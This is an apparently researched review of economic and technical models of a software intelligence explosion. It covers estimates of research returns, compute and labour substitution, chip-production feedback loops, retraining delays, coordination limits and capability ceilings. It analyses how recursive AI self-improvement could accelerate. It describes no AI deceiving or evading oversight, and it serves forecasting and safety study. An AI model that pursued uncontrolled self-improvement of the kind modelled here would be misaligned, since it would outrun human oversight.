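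Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, and assumed that software efficiency tripled each year. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, even before any correction for what would happen if compute stopped growing.

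The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It relies mainly on the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli combined this rate with three estimates for training and estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

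| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

These estimates make an r above 1 plausible but are too uncertain to establish it, and their intervals cover only some of the possible errors. They also share some data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

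### Errors in the estimates

Counts of authors or papers can bias r in either direction. A count of language-model papers leaves out useful work from neighbouring fields. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of language models but owe much to research on computer vision. If the omitted work grew more slowly than the counted work, the count overstates the growth of research effort and r comes out too low, while faster growth in the omitted work makes r too high. Ho and Whitfill suspect that their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute is too low because it leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly.

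The estimates of r are probably too high because compute was growing. Some software improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their benefit appeared only because developers were using more compute each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that found efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If compute stopped growing, developers would no longer get the gains that come from moving to a larger scale, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

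The estimate of r depends heavily on which efficiency rate is used. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of threefold a year for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole development process. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, an efficiency gain of 1.5-fold implies an r of about 0.5, a threefold gain implies 1.3 and a tenfold gain implies 2.7. The comparison is rough because the rates cover different kinds of progress, but this range covers most of the published disagreement about r. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in that paper's model, more than learning all the other inputs together.

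Most of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The step from A to the number of AI researchers is straightforward if A measures how efficiently models run, but the usual data measure how efficiently developers train them. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model, which may not run more efficiently. To keep the equation, Chan and colleagues assume that the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they call questionable. Nobody knows the direction of the resulting error. In image recognition, the two kinds of efficiency improved at almost the same rate, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months. The problem affects Tadepalli's estimate less, though three of its four inputs still come from training.

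Estimates of r are too low if they leave out the improvements developers make after pretraining, when they refine a model, give it tools and find better ways to prompt it. According to Forethought, a single such technique often achieves what would otherwise take more than five times as much training compute. Anthropic once informally estimated that these techniques produced a threefold gain each year, about as much as better training algorithms. Including them would roughly double both the measured growth of efficiency and r, as long as the measure of research effort already includes the people who developed them.

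Head counts also miss gains in quality. If more researchers cannot make up for lower ability, a smarter AI system could add more to research than the equation allows. Chan and colleagues think this could make the true r higher, and Forethought suggests that counting new capabilities might double it. But Ho and Whitfill point out that the correction could instead lower r, because A would probably have grown much more slowly in the past if it measured intelligence instead of efficiency. With no agreed scale of intelligence, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

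Most of these corrections are guesses, and the large ones point in opposite directions. The problem of growing compute seems to deserve the most weight, because compute by definition stays roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion, and none of the historical data come from such a period. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software on a fixed stock of chips approaches some physical limit.

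### Before AI does all the research

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only after full automation. Before then, better software adds less to research effort, because people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by the percentage increase in research effort that follows from a 1% gain in software quality. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Under full automation, a 1% gain in software quality adds 1% to research effort, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1. With an r of 1.39, a 1% gain would have to add at least 0.72% to research effort.

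Tadepalli's model assumes that AI never takes over the last research task, although the share left to people keeps shrinking. An explosion then requires AI systems to become more efficient fast enough, which is the familiar condition on r, and to learn new tasks fast enough. If they only become more efficient, the tasks still done by people limit the whole process, and if they only learn new tasks, the same compute has to cover more and more work.

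Tadepalli estimates the second condition from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the threshold is again 1. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations, and both conditions hold in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

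Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require a one-point gain on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Acceleration was therefore not self-sustaining in September 2026, but the figure had been rising, and they do not rule out that it will soon reach 15%.

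## Whether computing power limits the loop, and what AI-designed chips add

The growth equation treats labour as the only input to research, but AI research also uses a great deal of compute. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train one model with it and one without it, and they often repeat the comparison at a larger size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its products and 90% to experiments. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed roughly fixed. A laboratory would have to divide those chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

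### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%, a cost-minimising company uses σ% more compute per worker. The inputs replace each other easily if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

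Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour (L) and one of compute (K), and both have equal weight. A standard formula gives its research output:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. A hundredfold rise in labour then gives a research output of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, which is slightly less than double. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

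| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

In the long run, the value of σ also changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort (r) need only exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

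### Two readings of the companies' records

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each one, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They looked at how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. For example, if relative pay doubles and compute per employee rises sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

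The estimate of σ based on total research compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's main training runs. If those runs grow tenfold, the same number of experiments takes ten times the compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They found a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

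The results differ because compute became cheaper relative to staff in one version and more expensive in the other. Over the decade, the companies moved research spending from staff towards compute. The price of raw compute fell sharply relative to pay, so they seem to have been switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do when two inputs can replace each other. However, training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Measured in experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on the input with the faster-rising price, as buyers do when they cannot do without something.

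The data cannot show which version is right. If raw compute were the correct measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it did. The data for the frontier version are worse, however. Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same throughout the data. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

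Whitfill and Wu also reran the analysis on parts of the data and with other price measures. The frontier estimate stayed near or below zero in every case. The estimate for raw compute was 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years from 2020, but only 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold and the other two estimates are above it. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive.

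### Returns corrected for compute

Ho and Whitfill published a simpler calculation alongside their estimates of r. They assumed that σ is 1, the borderline case, and again gave compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research effort by only 26% (2^⅓ = 1.26), and r has to be divided by three.

This puts all their central estimates of r below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. The estimate based on OpenAI's staff and compute, already slightly below 1, falls to 0.32. An explosion would need an uncorrected r above 3, which the top of their interval for language models, 3.21, barely exceeds.

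The correction would be right only if labour's weight stayed at a third while the workforce grew enormously. If σ is above 1, the weight rises as labour becomes abundant, and eventually no correction is needed. If σ is below 1, the weight shrinks towards zero, and dividing by three reduces r too little. The right correction therefore depends on σ, but dividing by three does show that an r of 1.2 or 1.9 is not enough if compute matters even moderately.

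### Reasons compute might matter less

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often use values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, estimated in other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap AI software progress at about six times its present pace if cognitive labour and compute are weighted equally. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such figures are a weak guide. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Substitution also appears easier in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days or weeks.

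Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a better researcher can choose better experiments and stop hopeless ones early.

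His most direct reply is that better software reduces the computing power each research experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then grow during an intelligence explosion even if the number of chips stayed the same.

One objection is that only near-frontier experiments count, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He adds that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the view that nothing can compensate for a shortage of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a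 world with fixed chips, because companies were adding staff and compute throughout that decade. Some algorithms have also been found to bring much larger gains at frontier scale, which limits how much small runs can reveal.

Some research needs few large experiments. Developers can build better tools around an existing model, or use its output as training data for the next one. The formula for complements describes a process limited by its scarcest input, but Davidson argues that a laboratory with several routes to better AI needs only one that isn't limited by compute. Such routes help most if they can produce large improvements, and nobody has shown how large those improvements could be.

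He also thinks the ceilings estimated from economic data are implausibly low. In his view, unlimited superintelligent labour would probably speed up today's research at least tenfold, and even a limit of thirtyfold is somewhat implausible. He bases these judgements on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the bottleneck has little effect early on and a large effect later. A hundredfold rise in labour multiplies output by 6 at the bottom of the range and by 10 at the top, while a hundred-thousandfold rise multiplies it by 20 and 316. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one happening despite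 compute limits at 10–40%. He also thinks returns are comfortably high enough if σ is 1, which conflicts with Ho and Whitfill's corrected figures.

Experiments inside AI companies could narrow this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They also suggest a cheaper experiment that varies the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

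### Tasks that are hard to automate

A shortage of human labour can limit research just as a shortage of chips can. If a project needs both code and a judgement about which experiment to run, people still have to make that judgement, however much code is available. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such limiting tasks weak links. He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

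Tadepalli calculates how tightly the remaining human tasks limit AI research. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and the central value is 0.61. With unlimited AI labour on every automated task, the most research a fixed human staff can produce is:

maximum output = output without AI × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

If people still do half the tasks, maximum output is about six times what they could produce without AI, including the gain from moving everyone onto the tasks AI cannot do. If people do 10% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times, and if they do 1%, it is over 100,000 times. So the remaining human tasks limit research severely if their share stops shrinking, but much less if it keeps falling.

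An explosion requires this maximum to at least double each time the total research done doubles. With a σ of 0.61, the human share must fall by at least 24% per doubling of research. Tadepalli's central estimate is a fall of about 60%, which raises the maximum roughly elevenfold. In 7% of the simulations, slow automation of tasks is the only thing that prevents an explosion.

The estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but a five-minute judgement about which idea to pursue may be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would remain a limit even if AI automated tasks quickly.

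Uneven automation could also cause only a brief acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that can improve only one of two processes that a model needs. If each process uses half the compute, cutting one's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. They expect the largest early gains where checking an idea takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as in designing new model architectures.

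### Chips designed and built by AI

The compute bottleneck argument rests on a fixed stock of chips, but AI could help improve and produce chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

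| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

The percentages are the researchers' rough judgements. They apply once AI has taken over all the work in a loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The software figure depends largely on an estimate that each doubling of cognitive effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

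The estimate for chip technology is higher because past research on it has brought better returns. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has brought about five doublings in computations per dollar. Some of those inputs were physical, so thinking alone would bring fewer, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits. Still, five is high enough that the figure can be lowered for both reasons and stay above one.

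The argument for chip production depends less on new ideas. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. Any improvement in their design then makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could work against this, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. Factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but the researchers estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate their own training data for it. Chip design should come later, since specialists outside the AI companies pass much of the knowledge to one another and tests often need physical equipment.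 Chip production should come last because it needs advanced robots.

If compute does stop the software loop, progress could still accelerate later as AI improves the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year. Steady growth makes progress faster than it would be with a fixed stock, but hardware contributes to a runaway acceleration only if its growth rate keeps rising.

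### Feedback across the whole economy

Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth can still cause it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, whose software then helps chip designers. There is also economic feedback, because higher output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

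Suppose, for example, that 1% better software raises the pace of software research by 0.7% and of hardware research by 0.4%, while 1% better hardware raises the pace of hardware research by 0.7% and of software research by 0.4%. Neither sector can sustain acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement raises the pace of its own research by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of research in each rises by 1.1%, so growth speeds up. For larger networks, economists put all these effects in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, is above 1.

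*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, explains that the condition depends on labour's share of income, how fast ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of only 13% is enough for explosive growth, and 8% doubles the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns in hardware have diminished much less than elsewhere.

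In their best-known simulation, which is calibrated to recent AI trends, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. They call this a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is better read as extremely rapid growth until something outside the model stops it.

Both the 13% threshold and the six-year figure assume that σ between tasks is 1, which rules out weak links. That assumption is the main reason they look so different from Jones's conclusion that AI must take over the vast majority of tasks. With weak links, expanding a large AI workforce adds less and less, and growth tails off. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy only slightly past the threshold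 could take many decades to reach the explosive phase.

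## Limits from waiting time, coordination and ceilings

In the growth equation, each small rise in software quality immediately enlarges the research workforce and so speeds up progress. In practice, AI systems have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model with it before it helps them do better research. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this waiting time makes the most extreme kind of takeoff much harder to achieve.

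Ord compares the AI self-improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough. In AI loops, the time each round of improvement takes varies far more. An agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

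### Shorter rounds and bigger gains

Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months. The table compares two ways later rounds could get shorter. In one, the second round takes 6 months (12/2), the third takes 4 (12/3) and the fourth takes 3 (12/4). In the other, each round takes half as long as the one before.

| Rounds completed | Total months if round n takes 12/n | Total months if each round takes half as long as the last |
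|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 21 |
| 10 | 35 | just under 24 |
| 1,000 | 90 | just under 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 | just under 24 |

The length of a round tends to zero in both cases, but the total time in the middle column grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability at that date is also finite, however large the gains. In the right-hand column, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, so capability becomes infinite by month 24 even if every round adds the same small amount.

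Ord proves the general rule. If Tₙ is the length of round n and Gₙ is the gain it brings, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite

Capability cannot become infinite at a finite date if rounds shrink too slowly, however large the gain from each round. A minimum round length of even one second is enough to prevent it.

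A fixed generation time delays explosive growth and keeps capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it does not keep AI near its starting level. Suppose capability starts at 1, each round takes three months, and each round adds the square of current capability. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, passes three million after 15 months and reaches about ten trillion after 18. If the same gains came continuously instead of in rounds, capability would become infinite after three months.

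The same example shows why doubling times can mislead. Capability's doubling time falls from three months to about eight days by the fifth round, although each round still takes three months. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies capability by the same factor every year. Growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. For example, if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. In the most extreme kind of growth, the curve goes to infinity at a particular date, called a vertical asymptote or singularity.

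In the standard growth equation, acceleration always leads to a singularity if the returns to research effort (r) stay above 1. Ord finds that once rounds of improvement take time and cannot become arbitrarily short, the normal outcome is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. A few months of rising growth rates would not be enough to tell whether a singularity was coming, because that depends on the size of later gains and the length of later rounds. An r above 1 in past data is therefore better evidence that progress would start to accelerate than that it would keep accelerating.

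Ord expects a minimum generation time because the quickest loops improve only a small part of an AI system. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model underneath stayed the same. He describes a plausible takeoff in four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humans do the research | Exponential at the human pace |
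| 1 | Automation shortens the rounds | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Rounds reach their minimum length | Exponential at a much higher pace |
| 3 | Capability nears a ceiling | Growth slows, then levels off |

For example, if every round improves capability by half and rounds shorten from a year to a minimum of a month, growth rises from 1.5-fold a year to about 130-fold a year and then stays there. The minimum generation time makes takeoff longer than the smooth equation predicts, but it doesn't limit how high capability can eventually rise.

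The second phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but does not derive from data. If the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the problems getting harder, the gain per round keeps rising and so does the growth rate. If it falls short, progress slows even before it nears any ceiling. Ord also stresses that growth doesn't have to accelerate to be dangerous, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

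### The choice of scale

The apparent shape of growth also depends on how researchers measure capability. Progress in chess, for example, looks linear in ratings but exponential in the odds of winning. If a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it is growing faster than exponentially, but its logarithm is growing more slowly than exponentially.

Converting a quantity to a scale with a maximum can remove a singularity, but taking its logarithm cannot, because if the quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. For example, an AI that makes an error in 1% of hour-long tasks works for about 100 hours between errors. At an error rate of 0.1% it works for about 1,000 hours, and at zero the time between errors is infinite. An infinite time between errors just means that the AI succeeds at 100% of these tasks.

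Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the time between errors. The time horizon could become infinite for routine computer work while the AI still learned slowly from experience or lacked creativity. The efficiency measure in the standard growth equation tracks how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, so the equation describes explosive growth in research labour but not how much more intelligent each researcher becomes.

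### Training runs

Long training runs are the most obvious source of waiting time. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training times for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months around 2027, the length beyond which runs would stop making economic sense.

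Companies would have strong reasons to reverse this trend during an explosion, because a model that took nine months to train would be outdated before it was finished. Forethought's Eth and Davidson explain how companies could shorten their training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. Developers could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

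If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together take less than 20 months. At 75%, they take less than eight months. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. But they acknowledge that developers might need all their efficiency gains to keep progress accelerating, leaving none to shorten the runs.

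Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, gives two estimates of the delay from retraining. The first assumes that, without retraining, software quality has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, training time also has to halve for the whole cycle to run twice as fast. This requires one more doubling of efficiency, six instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

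Retraining has a larger effect on the most explosive scenarios. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software quality, it now doubles only after every two, so the process takes twice as long.

Davidson's other estimate comes from a spreadsheet model in which, when full automation begins, software improves about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months then pass before capability becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would hit some other limit first, so the comparison between columns matters more than the totals.

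| Doublings of software quality needed to double the pace | No retraining (months) | First run takes 30 days (months) | First run takes 100 days (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first estimate. The estimates differ because retraining causes a longer delay when automation arrives suddenly. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that developers shorten their training runs as AI takes over more of the research, so the runs are already short by the time of full automation. The spreadsheet is based on the assumption that full automation arrives while runs still take one to three months.

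The spreadsheet may still understate the delay. In it, developers can keep updating one model, so new training adds to the old, whereas training from scratch would discard the earlier work. Training can also speed up indefinitely in the spreadsheet, which Ord considers unrealistic.

Developers might avoid much of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. The spreadsheet leaves these methods out, and Davidson thinks large gains from them could allow a very fast takeoff without new training runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go. Ord's argument about agents that redesign their own tools suggests that some of these gains would run out quickly. Gains from further training might last longer because it can change the model itself.

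### A million researchers and ten minutes

The growth equation implies that a laboratory could always speed up a round by adding researchers, which would make waiting time matter less. If software quality doubles every four and a half months and λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour, is 0.5, the equation predicts that roughly 400 million times as many researchers could double software quality in ten minutes.

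In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that no number of researchers could do this. In his example, engineers are trying to speed up production at a robot factory. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at the same time, but somebody has to build the simulator first.

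Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer:

useful research = the smaller of (available research labour, labour that current tools can coordinate)

If a company can run a million AI researchers but has the tools to coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing. Better tools raise the limit. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

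AI research is hard to divide up for two reasons. First, some computations cannot start until earlier ones have finished, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all include problems whose steps must be done in order. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

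Even a computer cannot try everything at once. A model with ten trillion internal numbers, each either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, which is far too many to store, let alone test.

AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Each new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and copies can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of today's AIs also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, a physicist who disagreed with Einstein.

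Growth after the jump depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the research workforce, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

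To illustrate the three cases, suppose that each time software quality doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, each twice as productive, so its research labour quadruples. Each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, and the first takes four months.

| Growth in usable research labour at each doubling | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
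| Triples | 4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Doubles | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Available labour is the same in all three rows, so measuring workforce growth could not distinguish them. Past estimates of r have the same problem. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, historical data contain little evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

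*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual version of this limit, which it credits to Trammell. A growing AI workforce would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide up, so each further increase in its size would speed up research by less, but there would be no fixed size beyond which more researchers are useless.

Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same length of time to work on it. They could see at what size extra agents start to mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and then how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

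Past improvements to NanoGPT could provide further evidence. If most of them work independently, many agents could have found them at the same time, but if each depends on the one before, agents would have had to find them in order. Results from NanoGPT would probably overstate how fast research on leading models could go, since tests on a small model finish quickly.

### Ceilings on software quality

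The standard growth equation has no ceiling. In it, ideas get harder to find at a constant rate, so progress may slow but never stops. Eth and Davidson point out that in reality r would fall to zero at the physical limits of a fixed stock of chips, because more research would bring no further improvement.

A takeoff can therefore be explosive at first and still stop early. Suppose λ is 1, r starts at 2 and falls by 0.25 with each doubling of software quality, and the first doubling takes four months. The next few doublings get quicker, and the fifth and sixth take about six weeks each. By then r has fallen to 1, so progress starts to slow. After 19 months, software quality is 256 times its starting level, but the ninth doubling takes more than two years and is the last.

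Ord lists several possible ceilings on AI capability, at different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The energy and materials within reach limit the total amount of thinking. Progress might also stop at the limits of silicon chips, which may be far less efficient than physics allows, or of neural networks, which may be far worse than the best possible algorithms. A flaw in an AI's initial design might also keep it from improving further. Two projects that begin with different methods could therefore end their intelligence explosions at different levels of capability.

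Training data is another possible ceiling. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts may also struggle to provide examples that AI can learn from once it surpasses them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that data shortages will slow progress without stopping it, because AI can already produce better-than-human training data through reinforcement learning. That method works best where a computer can check answers quickly, as it often can in programming. In biology, AI may have to wait for laboratory results, so its abilities could level off much earlier there than in software.

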